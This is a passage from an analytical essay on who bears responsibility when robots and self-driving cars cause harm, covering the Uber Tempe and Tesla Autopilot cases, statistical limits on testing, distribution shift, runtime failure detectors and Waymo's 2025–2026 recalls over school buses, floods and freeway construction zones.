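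But the company had made her inattention more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, over about ten months, it caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Researchers had known for decades that people who supervise a machine that seldom fails tend to stop paying attention. The driver is a rather predictable part of the environment in which such a car works, so a designer who relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes has to anticipate that person's mistakes too.

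The city, the state and Herzberg also contributed. The city had laid a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a path, next to signs prohibiting crossing. Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before it tested cars on public roads. Herzberg crossed illegally and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed failings by Uber and the state, along with Herzberg's illegal crossing, as contributing factors.

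Criminal charges, by contrast, were brought only against Vasquez. A county prosecutor concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records her conviction on 28 July 2023 and a sentence of supervised probation, which NHPR reports was three years.

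The safety driver deserved some blame, so she was not simply an innocent person caught between a machine and the public. The crumple zone metaphor fits the overall result better than it fits her. Several people at Uber had made decisions that the NTSB linked to the death, but none of them was taken to court. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

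### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami did have to answer that question about Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

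Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had built Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and that its marketing made people trust the system too much. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the division of fault may not be final.

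The argument about motorways concerns the operational design domain. Tesla could foresee that drivers would use Autopilot on roads with junctions, even if it could not foresee this particular crash, and it could have stopped the system from working on those roads. Uber had similarly restricted its test cars to driving themselves on routes it had mapped, but this did not help in Tempe, where the crash happened on a mapped route.

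The verdict shows that a court can hold a careless user and a maker responsible for the same death. Whether one third was the right share is less clear, because jurors have no formula for such percentages and another jury might have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence. The percentages also mattered more in Florida than they would under the European directives. In Florida each party normally pays only its own share of the compensation, while the directives let the injured person recover everything from the maker.

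### How people divide blame in experiments

Psychologists have studied some of the ordinary habits of blame that jurors bring to a trial. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with faulty automation. In the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, both the human and the machine had made mistakes.

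How autonomous a robot seems can also affect how much people blame it. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) describe an experiment by Furlough and colleagues. When the researchers presented a robot as autonomous, participants blamed it almost as much as its human partner. When they presented it as non-autonomous, participants blamed it about as much as environmental factors. The effect is not settled, because in another study that Stedtler and Leventi cite, participants assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. If Furlough's result holds, a firm that advertises its robot as autonomous may shift some of the blame from people to the robot, as the 2010 group feared.

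The bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, in which participants blamed programs about as much as people, also covered other kinds of responsibility. Participants read short descriptions based on 100 real defendants in Florida. A program or a person advised on bail in one experiment and decided it in the other. Participants then judged eight statements about the program or person, for example that it should protect the defendant's rights, or that it deserved blame. They also held programs and humans about equally liable, but gave humans more of the forward-looking duties. People were apparently willing to blame a program for failing at a job they had not really entrusted to it. The experiments compared a program with a person in the same role, so we cannot infer from them how participants would have divided blame between a user and a maker.

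A court or a company could not work out a fair division of responsibility from these results. Participants react to a few sentences about an imaginary or simplified case, and a change of wording can shift the blame even when what each person did stays the same. Stedtler and Leventi also mention two biases that would distort judgements of real accidents. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which makes designers look more careless than they were. People also tend to credit many people for good outcomes but blame only a few for bad ones.

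### Whether shared responsibility becomes nobody's

The usual objection to sharing responsibility is that each party will leave the work to the others. The supplier of the drinks robot assumes nurses will watch for falls, the nurses assume the supplier has tested for them, and the hospital assumes both have done their jobs. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" among the barriers to accountability in computing, and Elish builds on her work. If the bias towards blaming a few people is as common as it seems, one person, often the nurse on duty, may well be held responsible for work that nobody had agreed to do.

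This is a serious objection to vague sharing, but a weaker one to the idea that several people can be responsible at once. Compensation is a fixed sum, so one party can pay less if another pays more, but blame is not divided this way. If two engineers notice a cracked part and both keep quiet, neither is half as guilty because the other kept quiet too. Similarly, Uber decided to run its cars with one driver, and that driver was watching television, but neither party's conduct makes the other's any better.

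Duties that people must carry out beforehand have to be divided, or at least assigned. Before the drinks robot starts work, the supplier could agree to report how much patients drink and when. The ward could agree to record wet beds and falls, and the hospital could give a named manager the job of comparing the figures and the power to withdraw the robot. Some of these checks should overlap. Boddington notes that health services ideally duplicate responsibilities so that one person catches what another misses. But an overlapping check only works if the second person has time to make it. Adding "monitor the robot" to the duties of a nurse who already has too many patients mainly determines who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

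Sharing responsibility does little to reduce the designer's duty, and in some ways adds to it. The designer has to find out who knows the ward, ask them, and build a robot that they can understand and stop. The supplier is also the only party whose robots work in many hospitals. One ward might put three extra falls in a month down to bad luck. If twenty hospitals send in their figures, the supplier can see that falls rose in most of them after the robots arrived, and warn the rest.

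## Why changes in a robot's environment cannot be fully predicted

The supplier of the drinks robot can warn other hospitals about falls only after some patients have fallen. To prevent the first falls, its designers would have to know beforehand what the robot will encounter on each ward and how the wards will change. They can never know all of this. More work reduces some kinds of ignorance but hardly reduces others, so designers deserve much more criticism for missing a danger that another month of testing would have revealed than for missing one that no amount of testing would have. Most causes of unpredictability also affect robots that never learn, although Matthias treated it mainly as a feature of machines that learn.

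### Too many combinations

Suppose the designers of the medicine robot describe a hospital corridor by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the floor is wet, the lights are dim or someone is on crutches. Each extra condition doubles the number of possible situations, so 20 conditions give 1,048,576 situations. Testing each for one minute would take about two years without a break. With 30 conditions, it would take about 2,000 years.

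Many combinations never occur, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used data from movement sensors worn by people, not robots, but the arithmetic is the same. They sorted recordings of two people into 14 activities, then by six ranges of tilt and three levels of intensity. This gives 252 combinations, but only 78 appeared in the data. Some of the others are presumably impossible, such as lying down with an upright chest. Others may be possible but didn't happen in roughly an hour of recordings.

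Testers can also save work if most failures depend on only two or three conditions at once. A robot that skids when it turns on a wet floor will probably do so whether or not a visitor is carrying flowers. Twenty yes-or-no conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, so there are 760 settings to check. Each test checks 190 of them, and eight carefully chosen tests cover all 760. Covering every group of three conditions takes more tests, but still far fewer than the roughly one million needed to try every combination.

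More effort therefore removes most of this limit. It does not remove accidents that need an unusual coincidence of four or more conditions, or the effects of conditions that nobody listed. If no one thought of glass doors, a million tests of the other 20 conditions will not show what the robot does in front of one.

### What a clean record proves

Trials in real corridors partly avoid this problem because they expose the robot to things the designers did not think of. But rare dangers may not appear during a trial, and a simple calculation shows how much a trial without accidents can prove.

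Suppose the robot has the same chance p of failing on every trip, independently of the other trips. The chance of completing n trips without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long record without failures would be very unlikely. To find the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time, we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trips without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 3/n.

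Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications.

A million trips without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 failures per million. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week could have that record and still average 1.5 failures a week afterwards. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record cannot show this. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits compounds the rule's pessimism. For example, a firm that applied the rule separately to ten kinds of failure and added the results would get a limit of 30 per million, although a million trips with no failure of any kind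 support a limit of 3 per million for all ten together.

Doubling the number of trips only halves the limit. To show that its whole fleet will fail no more than once a year on average, the firm must run the whole fleet for three years, or 78 million trips, without a failure. The calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout. If the city changes its street barriers in the second year, or the firm updates the software, the earlier trips become weaker evidence about the robot's present risk.

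The assumption that trips are independent is also doubtful. The firm learns much less from a million trips along the same dry pavements than from a million trips in varied places. More effort in testing helps, but only until the test takes so long that the environment changes before it ends.

### Kinds of situation nobody has met

Past observations can be used to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

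Suppose the medicine robot's designers have recorded 10,000 encounters in corridors and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of these kinds occurred only once. The estimate is that about 40 in 10,000 further encounters, or one in 250, will be of a new kind. This share falls gradually as the new kinds become familiar.

The number of kinds seen only once helps estimate how often a new kind will appear. Of the 10,000 encounters, 40 were of a kind that appeared only once. Any of those 40 would have been new if it had come last, so a randomly chosen last encounter would have been new 0.4% of the time. If the hospital has not changed, the next encounter should be much like a randomly chosen one, with about a 0.4% chance of being a new kind.

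If the estimate is still 0.4% at the end of a trial, the designers know that the trial was too short to show them everything the robot will commonly meet. But they can't learn from the estimate what the new kinds will be or whether any of them is dangerous.

The share of encounters that count as new also depends on how designers sort them. Almost nothing will count as new if glass doors, fallen curtains and ladders are all filed under "obstacle", but the share rises if each has its own category. When Pal and colleagues divided the activities in their sensor data more finely, a larger share of cases belonged to kinds with few examples. Under their finest division, about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five. They got a similar figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that this is a general problem in machine learning. That conclusion seems too strong,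 because anyone who divides a small set of observations finely enough will get a figure close to 100%. The useful division separates situations the robot handles differently, and designers often discover it by watching the robot fail.

Further observation usually reduces the unseen share, but it may fall very slowly if the hospital contains a great many rare things. An estimate made before the new wing opened is also of little use for that wing.

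### Learning from the past

Makers would like a guarantee that a robot that has learned from past examples will behave well in future. Marino and Tamburrini considered whether machine learning theory could provide one. They looked at *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which sets fairly demanding standards for success.

In this theory, a learner receives random examples from a fixed probability distribution and must find a rule with a reasonable amount of computing. The rule must be "approximately correct", meaning that its error rate is at most ε, and the learner must "probably" succeed, meaning with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest case, the learner has H possible rules and picks one that fits all m of its examples. A rule with an error rate above ε would fit them all with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, the same expression as in the rule of three. Any of the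 H rules might be a bad one that fits by luck, so the guarantee holds if H × (1 − ε)^m is at most δ. This is true when m is at least (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With a million possible rules, about 17,000 examples are enough to keep the error within 0.1% with 95% confidence. The designers need not know anything about the distribution the examples come from, but the robot's future cases must come from the same one. If the hospital changes, the guarantee no longer applies, however many examples the robot learned from.

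Marino and Tamburrini add that the theory does not limit how disastrous the rare errors may be. A medicine robot that makes one wrong decision in a thousand might wait outside a lift for no reason, or it might drive into a patient, and both count equally as errors under the guarantee. Designers can partly solve this by counting only dangerous errors, but they would then want an error limit much lower than 0.1%, and the number of examples needed would rise in proportion. A limit of one in ten million would require about 170 million examples in the case above.

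The PAC standard is also hard to apply in practice. Researchers have proved that learners cannot meet it for some classes of rule that are quite simple to state, and the theory assumes that every training example is labelled correctly, which is often unrealistic. Engineers therefore usually rely on testing the robot with examples they kept out of its training, and assume that these are "representative" of what it will meet. Marino and Tamburrini think this assumption is as hard to justify as induction, the practice of inferring what will happen from what has happened.

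In hospitals and streets, there are usually specific reasons to expect next year's surroundings to differ from last year's. Collecting more data about the past cannot remove this limit on prediction, but a designer can reduce it by asking the hospital what it plans to build next year. Philosophers have also never settled how to justify induction in general, but this doubt does little to excuse a robot's designer, because it applies equally to building bridges and baking bread, where it does not excuse carelessness.

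### When the mix of situations changes

Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the situations a robot was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. Such a shift can make a robot less safe even if every situation is familiar.

Suppose a delivery robot makes errors in 0.1% of cases in ordinary conditions and in 20% when the street is flooded. Its overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Pal and colleagues use the same formula to combine a system's accuracy in well-covered and poorly covered cases.

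- If floods make up 0.01% of cases, the overall error rate is 0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 20%, or about 0.10%.
- If floods make up 1% of cases, it is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.30%.

The robot has not changed, but it makes three times as many errors now that the climate is wetter. Floods used to account for about 2% of its errors and now account for two thirds. A firm that tested the robot on 10,000 random cases before the climate changed would have expected to see one flood, so it could hardly have learned how often the robot fails in floods.

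Designers can remove much of this problem if they think of floods. They can test the robot in flooded streets, discover the 20% error rate, and tell operators to keep it indoors when heavy rain is due. A wetter climate would then make the robot less useful, but not necessarily more dangerous.

This doesn't work for things that did not exist at the time of the tests, such as the cable barriers, because nobody has an error rate to put into the formula. It also works poorly when the same sight takes on a new meaning. A hospital might use yellow lines to mark floor that must stay clear, and later paint identical lines to show visitors where to queue. The robot's camera picks up the same lines, but driving along them is no longer safe. If the designers test the robot again on old recordings, it will still score very well, because the lines had their old meaning when the recordings were made.

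Firms can monitor their robots for signs that conditions have shifted. But Pal and colleagues point out that this monitoring needs data from actual use, so it can only detect a shift after it has begun.

### When the robot changes its surroundings

Sometimes the robot itself causes the change. When nurses learn that the medicine robot always stops for people, some may begin to step in front of it without looking. The hospital may forbid staff to park trolleys on the robot's route, and visitors may then start leaving wheelchairs in the empty space. A town that licenses one firm's delivery robots may soon have five firms' robots on its pavements, and may rewrite its rules about who gives way. The designers tested the robot before its presence had caused any of these changes.

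Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, used simulated homes to measure how a resident's responses to a robot affect its performance. They studied two existing programs, one of which they had developed with a colleague, for robots that move household objects to where a resident will need them, without waiting for an order. In earlier tests on fixed records of what residents did, the programs had scored 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards useful actions and penalizes useless ones. Patel and Chernova then let the simulated resident respond to the robot. In one version, a language model played the resident and could accept what the robot had done, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. In the other, the resident followed a simpler script. The programs' scores fell to between 0.002 and 0.30. In the worst case, the robot added about 16 actions for every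 10 that the resident would have performed without it.

Retraining did not solve the problem. Patel and Chernova retrained the programs every five days on everything that had happened so far, and one of them was designed to keep learning as a household changed. But the robot's mistakes had become part of the household it was learning from. Leaving out the actions the resident had rejected made the results worse, perhaps because the training data then looked even less like the home the robot worked in.

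Another program, which Patel and Chernova designed to infer what the resident was trying to do and to avoid repeating rejected actions, scored 0.39 and 0.45. Even a program that knew the resident's next moves in advance scored only 0.62 and 0.65, so the first program's shortfall is smaller than its scores alone suggest. The results also depend heavily on how the resident was simulated. The program that scored 0.002 when a language model played the resident scored 0.30 when a script did. Real people may be more or less forgiving than either simulation.

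The experiment shows that a good score on recorded data can be a poor guide to how a robot will perform once people react to it. Designers can learn more from long trials in real homes and hospitals. However, a trial with ten robots shows only how people adapt to ten, and nobody can observe how a city adapts to ten thousand until they are on its streets.

### The list that never ends

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a version of the designer's problem when they tried to write common sense as sentences in logic. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, calls it the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980). A rule for when someone can cross a river in a rowing boat has to add that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost unusable, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy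 imagines posing a puzzle about crossing a river to an annoying but inventive person, who objects that the boat might leak and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested using probabilities, since sea monsters are unlikely. He replied that people assume a normal crossing before the monster occurs to them, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Good and Turing's method partly answers this, because it estimates the chance of something new without specifying what it will be. But it needs a long record of similar crossings and a way to sort them into kinds. A robot in its first week in an unusual building has no such record, so McCarthy's point still holds there.

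McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first posed the related *frame problem* in 1969. McCarthy's later note *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines it as having to state everything that an action does not change. Their original example was a plan to look up somebody's number in a telephone book and then ring them. To prove that the plan would work, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 50 possible actions and 1,000 facts about a hospital, there could be 50,000 such statements, for example that opening a drawer does not move the lift.

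Logicians have since found much shorter ways to say that most things stay the same, and many of today's robots learn from data instead of reasoning from written facts, so the frame problem in its original form does not limit them much. But designers face a similar problem each time a hospital changes something. They cannot recheck every earlier test result after every change, so they have to decide which ones still hold. They normally assume that a change does not affect a result unless there is an obvious connection. This was a reasonable assumption when the ward with the flashing lamps introduced its new drug, but it turned out to be wrong.

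McCarthy proposed a formal rule instead of trying to complete the list of qualifications. Under this rule, a program assumes that nothing prevents the use of the boat except what follows from the facts it has. If it is later told that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can be used. McCarthy stresses that outside puzzles this assumption is only a conjecture. More effort would never finish the list, but his rule suggests that it need not be finished, because the phrase "unless something prevents it" covers leaks, missing oars and sea monsters without naming them.

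### Bounding what nobody can list

Similarly, if designers make a robot safe whatever it hits, they only have to predict that it will sometimes hit things, not what each object will be. A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a 60-kilogram robot has 30 joules at one metre per second and only 7.5 joules at half that speed. A low speed and a bumper that stops the robot on contact make a collision milder, whether the robot hits a ladder, a glass door or something not yet invented.

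This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can foresee what a robot will encounter. Most of the limits above concern individual events, and a designer who can cap the harm from a whole class of events doesn't need to know which will happen or when. Physical robots also injure people in a fairly small number of ways, such as striking, crushing or burning them, and these are much easier to list completely than everything a robot might encounter.

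But a ceiling protects only against the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A lower speed would not have prevented the seizure on the ward, or the falls among patients who drank more and then got up alone. The safe response to one danger can also create another. A robot that stops whenever something touches it is safer in a crowd, but if it stops in a doorway during a fire, it blocks the way out.

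Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that the world is open-ended, so nobody can predict "with precision over time" how machines and people will behave together. Designers can reduce this difficulty by limiting where the robot works. They can define an operational design domain and make claims only about the conditions it lists. Factories go further and put robots behind fences, which keeps most changes out.

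A street has no fence, and the domain covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. Suppose it limits the delivery robot to dry pavements, daylight and walking pace. The robot that hits a cable barrier on a sunny afternoon is still within all of those limits. Narrowing the domain would make such accidents rarer but would also exclude more of the places where the robot is useful.

### Detecting trouble as it happens

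Designers who cannot keep a robot away from unfamiliar situations can try to make it detect them and then stop or call a person. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots with learned behaviour will inevitably meet situations unlike those in their training and become unreliable in them. It presents a monitor called Sentinel, one part of which raises an alarm if the robot's behaviour becomes erratic from one moment to the next. This part should catch a robot that keeps changing direction in front of an unfamiliar object, but would probably miss one that drives smoothly into a barrier.

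Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared their own failure detector with twelve others. The robots were arms, most of them simulated, controlled by programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the four tests below, these programs completed only 40% to 64% of their tasks. Each detector used the program's internal signals to predict, while the arm was moving, whether the attempt would fail. Park and colleagues trained the detectors on some tasks, then tested them on those tasks and on others not used in training.

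They scored the detectors by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the scores of three of the detectors on familiar tasks and on new ones.

| Detector | Simulation 1 (LIBERO-10) | Simulation 2 (VLABench) | Real arm, cubes | Real arm, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
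| Mahalanobis, which measures unfamiliarity | 67.0%, then 51.3% | 63.7%, then 61.1% | 68.3%, then 68.1% | 77.9%, then 63.0% |
| SAFE-MLP (2025), which learns from past failures | 82.3%, then 77.5% | 78.8%, then 64.1% | 99.2%, then 79.7% | 78.4%, then 87.8% |
| Park and colleagues' detector, which also learns from past failures | 85.2%, then 83.4% | 85.6%, then 71.3% | 96.6%, then 91.4% | 96.8%, then 97.2% |

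The unfamiliarity detector did little better than guessing on the new tasks in the first simulation, partly because an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily dangerous. A robot may handle a new cup well, so a detector that reacts to every new cup will raise many needless alarms. The detectors that had learned from past failures did better, and the newest did best on new tasks in all four tests. Even so, its score dropped from 86% to 71% in the second simulation. A designer who had seen only SAFE-MLP's near-perfect score with the cubes would have overestimated how well it would do on new tasks.

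The novelty in these tests was also fairly mild. Park and colleagues chose the new tasks in advance from the same collections as the old ones, and the equipment stayed the same. A robot in a hospital that installs glass doors or changes its lighting may face much less familiar conditions.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Park and colleagues set the detectors to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful attempts, and averaged the results. At 20%, a medicine robot that makes 200 successful trips a day would call a nurse unnecessarily 40 times a day, and the nurses would soon ignore it. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but later warnings. The method that sets the alarm threshold guarantees the chosen rate only if new attempts resemble the successful ones used to calibrate it, so the guarantee no longer holds in a changed environment. Even when it holds, it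 doesn't limit the number of failures that the detector misses.

A warning must also come in time. When Park and colleagues used a general-purpose model to detect failures from the robot's video, it was right 71% of the time by the same measure and took 2.3 seconds per judgement. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel more than two metres in that time. Their own detector reached 84% and took about a thousandth of a second.

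Most monitors estimate risk from what is happening now. The monitor that Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) present in *ReAP* also forecasts what will happen if the robot makes its next movement, so it can raise the alarm beforehand. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning, in simulation and on real robots, though they describe general-purpose robot programs as "brittle during execution". The monitor learns from recorded successes and failures, so it is likely to work best on failures that resemble the recorded ones.

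Better detectors will probably reduce the number of surprises that end in harm, and the progress between 2025 and 2026 suggests that detectors can still improve. But a detector can use only the information it receives. If the delivery robot's sensors miss the cables between two posts, their data look like those from an empty pavement, the scene the robot encounters most often. On the ward with the flashing lamps, the robot had nothing unusual to detect, because it was moving down a corridor it had used for two years and flashing its lamp at the rate its designers had chosen.

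## Which situations have caught deployed robots unprepared

Deployed robots have mostly failed to handle things everybody knows about, such as school buses, floods and roadworks. The flashing lamp case, by contrast, was invented so that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The fullest record of such situations comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which carries passengers without a driver in more than ten American cities. A firm that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and recall them. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means sending them new software. In its filings, Waymo often describes what a car detected and what it did next.

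### Chains, school buses and dark traffic lights

The delivery robot that missed a cable barrier has a real counterpart in Waymo's cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The faults lay in how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Waymo's safety staff had identified the problem before NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024, but a software update that made such collisions much less likely did not reach every car until 26 December.

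The trouble with school buses came from a change in the robot itself. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses, or began to, and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software that had not caused the problem before. One moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a release of 20 August changed how it did so. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped bus was holding the bus up, and moved the car on.

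On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its self-driving cars passing a stopped school bus. The company sent a software correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and by then police had issued 12 citations. Nobody was hurt, but the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that one car had driven past a bus while a student was still in the road (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*).

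The failures continued after the correction. The district reported another on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, and the NTSB is investigating two more from January 2026. In one of the January cases, the car had stopped, but a remote assistant's mistaken answer let it continue, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

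In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, because only about two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and almost a year has passed since. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the ten months after, most would fall after the fix, although the monthly rate had dropped from ten to three. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the total is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, but that leaves out any incident for which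 nobody wrote a ticket.

Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called a September 2025 incident involving a stopped school bus an "edge case", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. But stopped school buses are common for cars that work in cities on weekday mornings. The way the two parts of the software combined was unusual, which is a better excuse but an incomplete one, because engineers can replay recorded encounters with stopped buses on each new release before it goes out. Such a test would have had a fair chance of exposing the fault.

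On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to a large part of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars stalled at dark junctions and blocked the streets. According to HeadTopics, one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo later said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as American drivers learn to do, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

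When a robot cannot handle a situation by itself, a common *fallback* is to ask a person. Waymo's designers had prepared for a dark traffic light, but apparently not for hundreds going dark at once. Waymo then updated the software so that cars would receive information about an outage and proceed more decisively, and revised its emergency procedures.

### A flood and a hidden police officer

In two cases from the spring of 2026, the car had the information it needed and still did the wrong thing.

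On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car then "proceeded at reduced speed". The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and called this restriction an interim remedy while it worked on a final one.

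A restriction like this works only as well as the forecast it is based on. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the first restrictions had missed some places, or slower roads, which the recall did not cover, had flooded too.

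On 8 May a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and filed the recall on 19 November. The recall was a software fix, and the cars may still drive through junctions where police direct traffic.

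### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. At a press event before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, listed the hazards its engineers had considered, including construction, police activity, motorcyclists riding between lanes, hydroplaning, animals and crashed vehicles. He said the company had studied them "deeply" and "made sure the Waymo (automatic) driver can handle them all", according to Baron.

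Five months later, on 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars dealt with closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both.

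Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and let remote staff help more if a car got into one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. By 29 June every car that could drive without a human had the update.

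The June remedy had been in place for three months when the next failures began. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

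The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, the only one then able to use freeways without a human. The autumn incidents involved the fifth and sixth generations, so some may have occurred in cars that were not part of the first recall. In the version of the recall paper that it filed on 2 July, Waymo wrote that newly built vehicles receive the latest software, so the newer cars probably had the same changes.

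On 11 November, without waiting for another update, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving without a human on any freeway in the state. The DMV, which licenses driverless cars in California, called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Rules it had adopted in April let it restrict part of a service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Each of the November recalls covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Keeping the cars off freeways is the only remedy so far for the problem with closed lanes.

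The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, when Highway Patrol cars were running a *traffic break*. Police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear debris or an accident ahead. A Waymo car tried to get past, and several officers had to block it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

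Hogan's reaction was a good general response to something unfamiliar, the kind designers also want from robots. But the situation was familiar to some people at Waymo. Kreitmann had mentioned police activity a year earlier, and Waymo had said it worked with the Highway Patrol to prepare for freeways. Someone there could have quickly described a traffic break.

### How foreseeable the failures were

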